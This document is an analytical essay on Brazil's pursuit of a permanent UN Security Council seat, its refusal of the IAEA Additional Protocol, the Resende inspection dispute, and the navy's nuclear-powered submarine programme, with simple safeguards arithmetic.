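The G4 draft would have given Brazil a permanent seat, but not the veto held by the five existing permanent members for at least 15 years. A seat on those terms would not have changed the outcome in October 2023, when Brazil, then an elected member and president of the Council for the month, drafted a resolution calling for humanitarian pauses in Gaza. Twelve members voted for it and two abstained, but the United States vetoed it.

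The G4 were willing to postpone the veto but not to give up the title of permanent member, which makes it more plausible that Brazil wanted the seat for status. A renewable seat of four years or more, as in the second of Annan's models, might have given Brazil much of the same access and faced less opposition from its neighbours, but Brazil refused it. Brazil could reasonably have argued that a country that accepts a lesser seat will never get the better one, and that four-year terms would have meant repeatedly fighting Argentina and Mexico for votes. The refusal therefore does not prove that status was the motive, but a government that wanted only influence would have shown more interest in the compromise.

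Brazil's official case for a permanent seat rests on equality, and some of its conduct supports this. The day after his 2024 speech, Lula told a press conference that the veto should be abolished, Brasil de Fato reported. Abolition would reduce the power of the five permanent members and give Brazil nothing that other countries did not also get. The proposal for new permanent seats is harder to reconcile with equality. The G4 draft would have raised the number of permanent members from five to eleven, left the other 180 countries without permanent seats, and kept open the possibility of new vetoes. In the 2024 speech, Lula wanted every state to have a seat in the governance of AI, but on the Council he wanted permanent seats for regions that lack them. One can defend this as fairness between regions, but not as equality between states. The regional argument would also be more convincing if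 Latin America had chosen Brazil to represent it, or could vote it out.

Domestic politics explains the campaign's intensity better than its existence. Every government since 1989 has kept the aim of a permanent seat in some form, but Cardoso did little about it, Lula did a great deal and Rousseff did less than Lula. Brazil's international rank did not rise and fall with these changes in effort. The clearest sign of neglect is that, after its term ended in 2011, Brazil had not arranged a candidacy for a prompt return to the Council. It returned in 2022 only because Honduras gave up its place in the regional queue. Brazil also owed the UN so much in these years that it had to make last-minute payments to keep its vote in the General Assembly, which indicates that international standing was not its highest priority.

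Winning votes at home is a poor explanation for the campaign, because foreign policy has little effect on Brazilian elections. Lula gave his 2026 UN speech less than two weeks before the first round of a presidential election in which he was a candidate. In *Lula faz último discurso do mandato na ONU nesta terça*, Groth (2026) expected him to defend Brazilian sovereignty amid tension with the United States and fears of foreign interference in the vote. That theme and his remark that Brazil does not fit in anyone's backyard may well have been aimed at voters. But the UN calendar fixed the date, and Lula had demanded Council reform at greater length in 2024, when he was not running for office. Those with a steady interest in the seat are diplomats and party leaders such as Lula, whose political identity includes an active foreign policy.

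### The Brazilian critics

Some of the best-informed sceptics of the campaign have run Brazil's foreign policy. Cardoso thought good relations with Argentina and the building of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, were more valuable than a seat Brazil might never get, and he did not want to damage either by campaigning for one. In 2010 Paulo Roberto de Almeida, a career diplomat and severe critic of Lula's diplomacy, listed the seat as one of the government's main goals and one of its failures. The industrialists who objected to the concession to China had a narrower complaint, which was that they would face cheaper imports for the sake of a campaign whose benefits, if any, would go to the diplomats.

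The campaign's critics argue that even a valuable seat justifies little sacrifice if Brazil is very unlikely to get it, and that Brazil makes the sacrifices whether or not it succeeds. The record since 2004 mostly supports them. Brazil spent money, lost lives and made a trade concession, and gained no commitment that it could not have had by giving up less. Defenders can answer that Brazil would have had other reasons for sending troops to Haiti and opening African embassies, and that if the Council ever does expand, a country that has stopped campaigning will not be considered for a seat.

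The second answer is a good reason to keep the candidacy alive, but not to spend heavily on it. Brazil seems to have reached a similar view without announcing it. It has withdrawn its soldiers from Haiti and has not made a comparable deployment since, and the campaign now consists mostly of meetings and speeches, which cost little. The critics therefore have a much stronger case against the policy of 2004 than against that of 2026.

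## Why Brazil refuses the Additional Protocol

Brazil can refuse the Additional Protocol on its own, whereas it needs other governments' votes to gain a permanent Security Council seat. The refusal seems to depend little on who governs. No Brazilian president has signed a protocol since the IAEA adopted the model text in May 1997. Lula did not, and neither did Bolsonaro, although he wanted close relations with the United States, the Protocol's main promoter.

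### What the Protocol adds

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly in buildings near those the IAEA regularly visited. Inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared but had no routine right to look elsewhere. *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hibbs, 2010) traces the Protocol to this failure and to North Korea's refusal in 1993 to help resolve discrepancies in its plutonium accounts.

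Ordinary safeguards require a state to declare its nuclear material. Under the Protocol, it must also report its uranium mines, the use of every building on a nuclear site, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, its fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years, and the manufacture of certain equipment, including centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit these places to check the declaration, usually at 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a nuclear site, they can ask to enter another building there at two hours' notice.

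The Protocol also lets the IAEA take environmental samples in many more places, including locations that the state never declared. Under ordinary safeguards, the agency already takes these samples at enrichment plants. Inspectors wipe a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles of dust. Enrichment plants shed such particles however carefully their operators clean, and a speck of highly enriched uranium is hard to explain in a plant that should make only reactor fuel.

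These rights change what the IAEA can conclude. For a state without a Protocol, its annual finding is only that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. For a state with one, it can conclude after some years of evaluation that all nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, because it has also looked for undeclared material and found no sign of any. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the Protocol's aim as assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. Ordinary agreements allow a "special inspection" at an undeclared place, but asking for one amounts to an accusation, and the IAEA has hardly ever done it.

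Nothing public suggests that Brazil has undeclared nuclear material today, but without a Protocol the IAEA cannot say that it has none.

Brazil belongs to a shrinking minority of states without an Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a full safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force at the end of 2024. Another 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither. Most of the 47 have little or nothing to inspect. In 2010, Hibbs found only six states with significant nuclear activities and no Protocol: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela.

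### The screens at Resende

The dispute that publicised Brazil's position was about ordinary safeguards, but it soon became mixed up with the Protocol. On 28 December 2003 *The New York Times* reported that Brazil was refusing a Protocol that Iran and Libya had accepted under American pressure. Brazil's science ministry replied that it already allowed surprise visits and objected only to parts of the Protocol, especially the intrusion into university laboratories. Luisa Massarani reported on the science news site SciDev.Net that the ministries of defence and foreign relations were drafting an alternative to propose to the IAEA.

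Brazil was then completing its industrial enrichment plant at Resende, and the IAEA had to agree on how to inspect it before the plant could start. When inspectors visited in early 2004, they found panels around the centrifuges. They asked for an unobstructed view of the machines and their connecting pipes. Brazil refused, citing industrial secrets, and the press reported the refusal in April.

Brazil argued that inspectors could do their work by measuring what went into the plant and what came out. Suppose that an operator feeds in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.71 per cent uranium-235, and declares a product at 4 per cent and a residue at 0.30 per cent. The uranium-235 that enters must equal the uranium-235 that leaves, so

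product = 1,000 × (0.71 − 0.30) / (4.00 − 0.30) ≈ 111 kg,

and the other 889 kg must be in the residue. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders and sample their contents. If 20 kg of product is missing, they will find out without ever seeing a centrifuge.

But this check works only for uranium that passes through the measured entrances and exits. An operator could feed in undeclared uranium through one hidden pipe and remove the product through another, and the records would still balance. Letting inspectors see the pipes makes this much harder. Seeing the centrifuges would also help, because a centrifuge's output rises with the length of its rotor and steeply with its speed. An expert who could count the casings and judge their size could estimate the plant's capacity and check whether the declared output accounted for all of it. But a competitor might learn something about the design from the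 same view, so both the IAEA and Brazil had technical grounds for their positions.

Roberto Abdenur, Brazil's new ambassador in Washington, made that case on 14 May 2004. He said nobody disputed that safeguards applied at Resende, and the question was how to balance inspection against Brazil's right to protect industrial secrets. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections* also reports him as saying that Brazil had never ruled out a Protocol and was studying one. He wanted other countries to acknowledge that Brazil was in a "special situation" because it had ended a nuclear weapons programme, and he complained of pressure "as if we have evil intentions". Abdenur was asking for recognition of what Brazil had given up, not just protection for its industrial secrets. To get it, he was willing to call the old programme a weapons programme, a description many Brazilian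 officials reject.

In October the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, said in Brazil that the United States did not suspect the country of wanting nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors returned to Resende that month to try out a compromise. On 24 November the IAEA announced an agreement in principle with Brazil. Inspectors would see the pipes, valves and connections leading to and from the centrifuges, but the centrifuges would stay behind panels. The plant opened in 2006.

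The compromise let Brazil keep its centrifuge design secret, as it said it wanted, while the IAEA could see the pipes, which were most likely to reveal any diversion of uranium. Some foreign analysts suspected that the panels were meant to hide a design partly derived from Urenco, the European enrichment company. Brazil denied this, and the compromise did not settle the question.

### The disarmament condition

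In December 2008 the government adopted a National Defence Strategy, which contains the closest thing Brazil has to a formal rule on the Protocol. Under this rule, Brazil will not accept additions to the NPT that extend its restrictions until the nuclear powers have made progress on their own disarmament, the treaty's central premise. The Protocol is technically an addition to a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, not to the NPT itself, but officials have applied the rule to it. Hibbs reports that Brazilian representatives told a meeting of nuclear exporters the same thing in early 2009.

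There is a reasonable bargaining argument for Brazil's refusal. Non-nuclear states made their main concession when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and accepting further inspections is one of the few things they still have to offer. If they accept them without getting anything in return, they will have even less influence over the nuclear powers.

The rule requires "progress" in exchange but sets no number of warheads. At the 2010 NPT review conference, Brazil said it needed greater progress first, including a timetable for disarmament. Brazilian officials also told Hibbs that Brazil would be less likely to sign if the United States failed to ratify New START, a treaty with Russia that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Senate approved New START that December. The treaty was in force for fifteen years, until February 2026, and Brazil did not sign a Protocol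 in that time.

This suggests that the condition had little connection with any step the nuclear powers were likely to take. It does not prove that the officials acted in bad faith, since they never promised to sign if New START passed. The dates also cast doubt on disarmament as the original reason. Brazil was already resisting the Protocol in January 2004, almost five years before the strategy, and its public objections then concerned laboratories and centrifuges.

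Brazilian officials have offered many reasons over the years for refusing the Additional Protocol. In June 2010 Samuel Pinheiro Guimarães, the minister for strategic affairs, attacked it as a tool of industrial espionage by advanced nuclear states. Others have called it unnecessary because Brazil's constitution and the Treaty of Tlatelolco already forbid nuclear weapons, but inspections exist to check whether states keep such promises. The reasons have changed while the policy has stayed the same, which raises doubts about whether any of them is the real one. Several ministries may also have supported the policy for different reasons.

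### An exception for two countries

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear trade and then had 46 exporting states as members, nearly made an Additional Protocol a condition for buying the two most sensitive technologies. These are enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The group's 1978 guidelines called for "restraint" in selling them but did not define the term, and from 2004 the members negotiated a list of conditions for buyers. The United States and other members wanted the list to include an Additional Protocol.

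Brazil and Argentina both belonged to the group, which decides by consensus, so either could block the new rules. South Africa also objected to the condition, although it had a Protocol of its own. Under a compromise drafted in late 2008, a buyer would need either a Protocol or a regional arrangement, approved by the IAEA, that worked towards the same objective. The draft named no country, but only the Brazilian-Argentine agency, ABACC, fitted the description. Turkey then held up agreement because it feared that another draft condition, on regional stability, would exclude it as a Middle Eastern state.

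The group adopted the new guidelines on 24 June 2011 at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that day that the group had recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as an "alternative criterion" to the Protocol, and predicted that Brazil's nuclear programme would gain greater access to technology. The guidelines, however, call for a Protocol or, "pending this", safeguards that include a regional system of accounting and control. This wording makes the regional system a stopgap, but it sets no deadline, and Brazil has relied on the provision for fifteen years.

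Hibbs had attacked the exception the year before, when it was still a draft. He argued that ABACC does not have the inspection rights set out in the Protocol. Its agreement with the IAEA resembles an ordinary safeguards agreement and gives no extra access to undeclared places. ABACC could adopt the Protocol's measures only if both governments told it to. In his view, exporters would undermine the effort to make the Protocol the worldwide standard if they treated ABACC as equivalent to it.

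Brazil and Argentina respond that ABACC provides a second set of inspectors from a neighbour and former rival, which the Protocol does not. In May 2026 Argentina called the result a more demanding regime than the NPT requires. This is true in that the NPT does not require a second inspectorate, but a second team visiting the same declared buildings gives little direct assurance about undeclared ones. Brazil and Argentina may well trust each other enough not to worry about undeclared buildings, but other countries have less reason to be confident, and Hibbs has the stronger argument on this question.

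Hibbs's fear for the worldwide standard looks less well founded. He counted 101 states with a Protocol in 2010, and the number has risen substantially since, so the exception did not stop others from signing. Hibbs also wanted exporters to demand a Protocol before any nuclear sale, including sales of ordinary reactors and fuel. They still do not, and the exception may be part of the reason.

It is doubtful that Brazil gained much in practice. Under the same guidelines, exporters should sell enrichment plants only in a form that the buyer cannot copy, so Brazil could have bought sealed machines but not the know-how it has wanted since the 1950s. It already had its own centrifuges, and no exporter is known to have sold it an enrichment or reprocessing plant since 2011. The guidelines were most valuable to Brazil as a defence, because it could keep refusing the Protocol without becoming ineligible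 for sensitive trade, and because every major exporter had agreed to treat its arrangement with Argentina as good enough for the time being.

### The 2026 review conference

At the 2026 NPT review conference in New York, Brazil (2026) told the non-proliferation committee on 5 May that Additional Protocols are "voluntary, sovereign instruments" that nobody could make a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. It maintained that ordinary comprehensive safeguards remain the standard the NPT requires. It also cited the IAEA's repeated finding that Brazil had diverted no declared nuclear material, which is accurate but is the most the IAEA can find without a Protocol.

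In a companion statement on peaceful uses the same day, Brazil (2026) called the right to nuclear energy "neither conditional nor derivative" and warned against using safety and security requirements as barriers to cooperation. The two statements form a single argument. If the right comes from the treaty itself, an exporter that demands more than the treaty requires is adding a condition to a right whose terms Brazil has already met.

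Brazil is right that the law does not require a state to conclude an Additional Protocol, and few governments would dispute it. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a site run by Hiroshima prefecture, the draft final document of the previous conference, in 2022, called concluding a Protocol the "sovereign decision" of each state but encouraged all states to do so. A United Nations record from August 2024 shows the Non-Aligned Movement, the largest bloc of developing countries, insisting on the same distinction between legal duties and voluntary measures. The disagreement is over the consequences of refusing. Brazil thinks there should be none, while many other governments think that a state with an enrichment plant should expect more questions, and perhaps less trade, if it declines the fuller inspection.

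During the negotiations over the 2026 text, Argentina (2026) asked on 12 May to add the word "voluntary" to the paragraph describing the Protocol and to replace "assurance" with "confidence", as in the 2010 document. It also wanted to delete "as soon as possible" from a paragraph encouraging all members to bring a Protocol into force, because the phrase seemed to set a deadline.

None of this wording was agreed, because the conference ended without a final document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never submitted his last draft for adoption. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure mainly to a clash between the United States and Iran over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Safeguards wording was a lesser complaint. The European Union's representative said it could have been stronger (United Nations,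 *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed, so the last agreed language on the Protocol still dates from 2010. Brazil finds that language acceptable and cites it to support its position.

### Centrifuge designs and the navy

Commercial secrecy is a good explanation for the panels around the centrifuges at Resende, because Brazil hid little beyond the machines and accepted an inspection method that protected them.

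Commercial secrecy is a weaker explanation of Brazil's refusal to sign a Protocol. The model text allows "managed access", under which a state may cover equipment or restrict inspectors' movements to protect commercially sensitive information, provided that the IAEA can still do its work. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all run centrifuge plants and guard their designs closely, and all three have a Protocol in force. The money at stake is also modest. In 2004 Brazil's science ministry expected home enrichment to save about $10.3 million a year once the country became self-sufficient, which it hoped would happen by 2014. In 2022 the Resende plant could still meet only about 70 per cent of the needs of Angra 1, the smaller of Brazil's two power reactors.

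The navy has more to lose. It designs and builds the centrifuges and supplies them to the civilian company that runs Resende. Ordinary safeguards apply to nuclear material, so they do not cover a workshop that makes rotors and holds no uranium. Under a Protocol, Brazil would have to declare such a workshop and describe the scale of its operations, and inspectors could ask to visit it. Brazil would also have to explain the use of every building at the navy's Aramar centre, which has enrichment facilities and the land-based prototype of the submarine's reactor. The special procedures that Brazil is negotiating for submarine fuel cover nuclear material and would not by themselves exempt the rest of the site.

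The evidence that this is the navy's actual reason is thin but consistent. Massarani reported in 2004 that military officers working on enrichment feared inspectors would go beyond legitimate checks on peaceful uses. Some scientists and environmentalist politicians, including the federal deputy Fernando Gabeira, favoured signing. The navy's interest would also explain why the policy has outlasted presidents with such different worldviews. It cannot be the whole explanation, because managed access applies to naval sites too, and Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, has had a Protocol since 1997. But Australia will receive sealed reactors from its allies and has no home-built enrichment technology to protect.

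Hibbs suggests that Brazil may also want to keep its past nuclear work secret. A Protocol would require it to declare stocks of high-level radioactive waste, which could reveal covert work from before the 1990s. Disclosure would be more embarrassing than incriminating, but it could reopen the argument about how close the armed forces came to a bomb. The navy wants to avoid that argument while it is asking other countries to trust its submarine.

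### Unequal treatment

Brazil's official complaint about discrimination has some substance. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states have Additional Protocols, but they chose which provisions to accept. The US protocol lets the government exclude any activity it links to national security. If Brazil signed, a Brazilian university might have to open a laboratory to inspectors when an American university could keep a similar one closed.

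India's treatment is even harder to defend. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted nuclear-armed India from its ban on nuclear sales to countries that have not put all their facilities under safeguards. India later brought a Protocol into force, but it imposes far fewer obligations than Brazil would have to accept. Brazil published its National Defence Strategy three months after the exemption, and Brazilians could fairly ask why a country that had renounced the bomb should face a new condition. But Brazil's government had let the exemption through when it could have blocked it with a single objection.

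In Brazil's refusal of the Protocol, a belief in equality is unusually hard to tell apart from a wish for higher rank. Abdenur's "special situation" sounds like a claim to rank, because it would set Brazil apart from ordinary members of the treaty. The 2011 exception did set it apart, together with Argentina. Yet Brazil's general position, that no state should have to sign a voluntary instrument, would give the same freedom to all 191 members. A wish for status also explains little about Brazil's choice, because a state that wanted other governments' respect might either refuse the Protocol to show its independence or sign it to join the group with the best safeguards record.

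### What Argentina's refusal shows

Argentina does not seek a permanent Security Council seat, but like Brazil it has no Additional Protocol. It is missing from the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), which lists every state that has at least obtained approval for one. Comparing Brazil and Argentina with three other countries that want permanent seats gives some idea of which motives matter.

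| | Seeks a permanent seat | Runs a centrifuge plant | Is building a nuclear submarine | Regional nuclear inspectorate | Protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | Yes | ABACC | No |
| Argentina | No | No | No | ABACC | No |
| South Africa | Yes | No | No | None | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No | Euratom | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | None | Yes |

Across the five cases in the table, seeking a permanent seat on the UN Security Council does not correlate with refusing the Additional Protocol. South Africa, which also gave up a weapons programme and also criticises the nuclear order, supports universal adoption of the Protocol. The table is equally strong evidence against explanations based on Brazil's centrifuges and submarine, because Argentina has neither and still refuses. Only membership of ABACC coincides with refusal in these cases. Having a regional inspectorate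 cannot be a sufficient reason, however, because the members of Euratom, the European inspectorate, that have no nuclear weapons brought their Protocols into force together on 30 April 2004, the same month that the Resende dispute became public.

ABACC may matter because it ties Argentina's and Brazil's decisions together. They share one safeguards agreement, and a Protocol to it would most naturally be joint. If Argentina signed alone, it would isolate Brazil and damage a partnership that both countries value more than the good opinion of the IAEA's other members. In that case, Argentina could be refusing for Brazil's sake while Brazil refuses for its navy's, and comparing the two countries would not help explain Brazil's motives. Alternatively, both may object for the same reason. The Loop's *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics* describes the two former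 rivals as united against an unjust nuclear order. A grievance that Argentina shares would have more to do with unequal rules than with an ambition to become a great power.

Argentina's recent foreign policy makes these possibilities somewhat harder to realise. President Javier Milei has aligned the country closely with the United States, and bne IntelliNews' *Russia-Argentina nuclear cooperation grinds to halt as Milei pivots to US* (2026) quotes Russia's ambassador as saying that civil nuclear cooperation with his country has stopped. Relations between Milei and Lula are bad. Argentina is also negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington to replace one that expires in 2027. NoticiasNet's *El Gobierno busca renovar su acuerdo nuclear con Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government hoped to sign it before the end of the year and officials described the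 technical details as complete.

Argentina has given no public sign that it will sign a Protocol, though a government in that position might be expected to do so as a gesture. Argentina's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement following the 19th Meeting of the U.S.-Argentina Joint Standing Committee* (2026) praises IAEA safeguards without mentioning the Protocol, and two months later Argentine diplomats were in New York asking for the word "voluntary". American law does not require a Protocol for the new agreement, so Argentina may have had no need to decide. Even so, one of Washington's closest partners in Latin America is defending the same position as Brazil, without Brazil's ambitions or its submarine, and while it has little wish to do Lula a favour. Status alone therefore cannot account for the refusal. In Brazil's case, the navy's interest in keeping its workshops closed is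 a stronger explanation, and the 2011 exception has made it easy for both countries to leave things as they are.

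## The nuclear-powered submarine

Brazil's navy has been trying to build a nuclear-powered submarine since 1979, and the workshops it keeps closed to inspectors exist mainly for this project. The submarine will carry only conventional weapons. It is named *Álvaro Alberto*, after the admiral who went to West Germany for centrifuges in 1953. The only countries that build nuclear-powered submarines today are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and India, all of which have nuclear weapons. The project therefore looks like a bid to join an exclusive group, but it also has ordinary military and industrial uses.

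### Why a navy wants a reactor

A conventional submarine runs on diesel engines near the surface and on batteries when it dives. The engines need air, so every few days the crew must raise a tube above the water to run the engines and recharge the batteries. Radar can detect the tube and sonar can pick up the engines.

Batteries also limit how far a submarine can travel at high speed. The power needed to push a hull through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed. A boat that doubles its speed uses about eight times the power, so it empties its battery in an eighth of the time and covers only a quarter of the distance. Conventional submarines therefore move slowly and work best when they can lie in wait where an enemy has to pass.

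A reactor needs no air and its fuel lasts for years, so food for the crew is the main limit on time under water. The voyage from Brazil's submarine base at Itaguaí, near Rio de Janeiro, to the mouth of the Amazon is about 4,000 km. At the planned top speed of 65 km/h, *Álvaro Alberto* would cover it in

4,000 / 65 ≈ 62 hours,

or about two and a half days. A diesel boat averaging 15 km/h would need eleven. Supporters often add that nuclear submarines are quieter, which is doubtful. A modern conventional boat on batteries usually makes less noise, because a reactor's pumps and turbines have to keep running.

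Brazil's official case for the submarine rests on the size and value of its waters. In a working paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, Brazil (2022) put its maritime area, which the navy calls the Blue Amazon, at about 4.5 million square kilometres. Around 85 per cent of the country's oil extraction takes place there, and sea routes carry 95 per cent of its foreign trade. Without an extension of the continental shelf that needed international recognition, the government research institute Ipea counts about 3.5 million square kilometres, which is still a large area for a few slow vessels to patrol.

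Brazil could not control these waters against a great power, but it could try to make them too dangerous to enter, which strategists call sea denial. This worked in the South Atlantic during the Falklands War. On 2 May 1982, the British nuclear submarine *Conqueror* sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, and Argentina's main warships stayed close to the coast for the rest of the war. Brazil plans only one such submarine, however, while Britain had several. Navies usually reckon they need about three to keep one at sea, since the others are undergoing maintenance or training, so *Álvaro Alberto* might be on patrol for four months a year.

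### Fuel, reactor and hull

Brazil makes the fuel itself at Aramar, where more than 1,200 people work. *Um sonho ainda distante* (Vasconcelos, 2025) describes the process. One plant converts uranium concentrate into a gas, and centrifuges raise its share of uranium-235. Other workshops turn the enriched gas into powder and then into fuel pellets. The submarine's fuel is to contain 19 per cent uranium-235, just below the 20 per cent limit for low-enriched uranium.

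Power stations need only about 4 per cent. A submarine benefits from richer fuel because refuelling is slow and may involve cutting open the hull. The Defence Ministry, in a presentation on gov.br, gives the reactor's capacity as 48 megawatts. This is heat, from which the generators should produce about 11 megawatts of electricity. Splitting one gram of uranium-235 releases roughly one megawatt of heat for a day. If the reactor ran at a quarter of its capacity on average, it would use

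12 MW × 365 days ≈ 4,400 grams,

or 4.4 kg of uranium-235 a year. A tonne of uranium contains 40 kg of it at 4 per cent enrichment, 190 kg at 19 per cent and 930 kg at 93 per cent, which is roughly the grade that American and British submarines use. No reactor can burn all of this, but the ratios show why the newest American and British boats can run for about thirty years on one load of fuel and why Brazil's will probably have to refuel.

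The navy wants to run a reactor on land before it puts one to sea. Its prototype, Labgene, is a full-size copy of the submarine's middle and rear sections, housed in a hall about 30 metres high at Aramar. The reactor heats pressurised water, which boils water in a separate circuit. The steam spins turbines that drive generators, and the current powers an electric motor that turns the propeller shaft. Engineers will test the turbines with steam from a fossil-fuel boiler before they load uranium.

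In May 2025 Vice-Admiral Celso Koga, who directs the navy's technology centre in São Paulo, expected Labgene to take another three years to produce any nuclear energy. The defence publisher Janes had earlier said it would be completed in 2027. According to Correio do Brasil's *Presidente anuncia investimentos em Defesa, no setor nuclear* (2026), Lula visited Aramar on 19 August 2026 to watch assembly begin on the prototype's nuclear section. A year earlier the navy had told Vasconcelos that assembly of what seems to be the same section was at an advanced stage, so it is hard to tell how much progress the ceremony marked.

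Brazil turned to France for the hull. Lula and President Nicolas Sarkozy signed an agreement in December 2008, and contracts for the submarine development programme, Prosub, followed in 2009. The French shipbuilder now called Naval Group would help Brazil build four diesel-electric submarines based on its Scorpène design, a shipyard and base at Itaguaí, and the non-nuclear parts of a fifth, nuclear-powered submarine, *Álvaro Alberto*. The nuclear-powered boat will be much bigger than the others, at 100 metres long and 6,000 tonnes, with a crew of about 100.

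Brazil's 2022 paper calls nuclear propulsion a "fully indigenous and autonomous project". That is fair for the fuel and mostly fair for the reactor, but not for the whole submarine. Admiral Eduardo Leal Ferreira, a former navy commander, has said that the French partners approved the submarine's basic design in January 2017. Janes also reported that the navy was seeking a contract with a group of French companies to help finish Labgene.

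### French praise and no French reactor

Brazil would like more help with the nuclear part of the project, but foreign governments have been readier to praise the project than to share reactor technology. French President Emmanuel Macron joined Lula at Itaguaí on 27 March 2024 for the launch of one of the conventional submarines, and described Brazil in terms few foreign leaders use. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that he spoke of a vision shared by "great powers" that cooperate for international order and do not want to be anyone's lackeys.

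News reports of the visit suggested that France would keep helping with the nuclear submarine, and the IAEA wrote to France in May asking for any relevant information. France replied in October that its cooperation concerned the conventional components and dated back to 2008. Macron had therefore offered Brazil recognition as a great power without announcing any specific new assistance.

Russia has been another possible partner. Before Bolsonaro visited Moscow in February 2022, Brazilian newspapers reported that the navy hoped for Russian help with the reactor, but no public agreement followed. Koga told Vasconcelos that countries with this technology do not share it, so Brazil has to do much of the work from scratch. Australia is now a large exception, because the United States and Britain have promised it naval reactors.

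### A date that keeps moving

In about 2015 Admiral Gilberto Hirschfeld told a congressional hearing that construction of the nuclear submarine would begin in 2016 and finish in 2023. Defesa Aérea & Naval, a defence news site, reported his warning that cuts threatened about 41 per cent of the project's R$31.8 billion budget (one real was worth about 19 US cents in September 2026). In 2015 Leal Ferreira, then the navy's commander, postponed the submarine to 2025 for lack of money, according to Army Recognition. By about 2021 Janes was reporting that construction would run until 2031, and the journalist Daniel Rittner later gave a target of 2034 or 2035.

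In September 2026, Petrov (2026) reported in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that the latest expected date was 2038. This is consistent with what specialists told Vasconcelos the year before, that they expected the submarine in the middle or at the end of the 2030s. In 2015, *Álvaro Alberto* was expected in 2025, so the date has slipped by 13 years in the 11 years since.

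The main cause is money, which comes from two budgets. Prosub pays for the hulls and the shipyard, while the Navy's Nuclear Programme pays for the fuel and the reactor. The Defence Ministry counted R$2.2 billion of investment in the nuclear programme between 2017 and 2021, or R$440 million a year. *Projeto nuclear da Marinha lidera gastos militares do Brasil* (Gonçalves, 2026), citing *Folha*, reports that the programme received only R$311 million in 2024 and then R$1.4 billion in 2025. The 2025 funding made it the country's largest military investment for the first time in recent history, ahead of the air force's Gripen fighter jets.

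Spending on the submarine did rise, but it ranked first partly because spending on the jets fell from R$1.6 billion to R$965 million when deliveries were late. If spending on the jets had stayed level, the submarine would have come second. In July 2026, *Brazil Navy Budget Freeze Threatens Nuclear Sub Program* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the government had blocked R$1.43 billion of spending, which put the submarine and the navy's new frigates at risk. According to Petrov, the navy says it needs another US$194 million a year, or about R$1 billion, the same annual shortfall that Rittner had reported earlier.

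Rittner also gives enough to estimate what Brazil has spent on submarines since the French agreement. The annual budget came close to R$4 billion in the early boom years and later settled at around R$2 billion, a figure that also covers a civilian research reactor. Suppose that it averaged R$3.5 billion for five years and R$2 billion for the other twelve up to 2025. The total is then

5 × 3.5 + 12 × 2 = R$41.5 billion,

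without adjusting for inflation. But this bought a shipyard, a base and most of four conventional submarines, so one should not read R$40 billion as the price of a nuclear boat that does not yet exist.

At Aramar, Lula admitted that money was the problem. He recalled visiting the centre in 2007 and approving R$1.4 billion, believing this would solve it. *Lula promete recursos para submarino nuclear e alerta para fuga de cérebros* (Correia, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that it had not. Lula promised steady funding and warned that engineers would otherwise leave for jobs abroad. Governments have made the navy such promises before, and he made this one three weeks after the budget freeze began.

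### Fuel that inspectors cannot follow

No state without nuclear weapons has put a reactor in a warship, so the IAEA has never had to safeguard a naval reactor. It normally compares the uranium that enters a plant with the uranium that leaves, as it does at Resende.

This no longer works once the fuel is in a submarine. The boat may be away for months, and in port the navy will not want foreigners near the reactor, whose design affects how fast and quietly the boat can travel. Even routine accounting could reveal secrets, because the amount of uranium-235 burned shows how hard the boat has been running.

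The quantities matter. Suppose that a submarine's core holds 500 kg of uranium at 19 per cent. If someone removed it and enriched it to 90 per cent, leaving a residue at 5 per cent, the product would be

500 × (19 − 5) / (90 − 5) ≈ 82 kg,

which contains about 74 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg in this form as roughly enough for one bomb, so a missing core could supply about three. Whoever took it would also have to hide the enrichment plant that did the rest of the work.

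Most states' safeguards agreements let them withdraw material from safeguards altogether for a military use that the NPT does not forbid, such as naval propulsion. The text of Brazil's Quadripartite Agreement is stricter. Under Article 13, special procedures replace the ordinary ones while the material is used for propulsion, including in a land-based prototype. Brazil must declare that the material will not be used in weapons during that time and must keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition. Ordinary procedures apply again once the material moves to another activity. But Article 13 does not define the special procedures, and it rules out any arrangement that would require the IAEA to approve the activity or to have classified knowledge of it.

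Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to negotiate these procedures, and sent a proposal on 25 May 2022. Talks between Brazil, the IAEA and ABACC began the next day. The IAEA visited the sites that autumn and presented its own outline of verification measures in November. In May 2023, its director general reported on the talks to the Board of Governors in document GOV/INF/2023/11, and Brazil supplied preliminary information about the facilities it planned to use.

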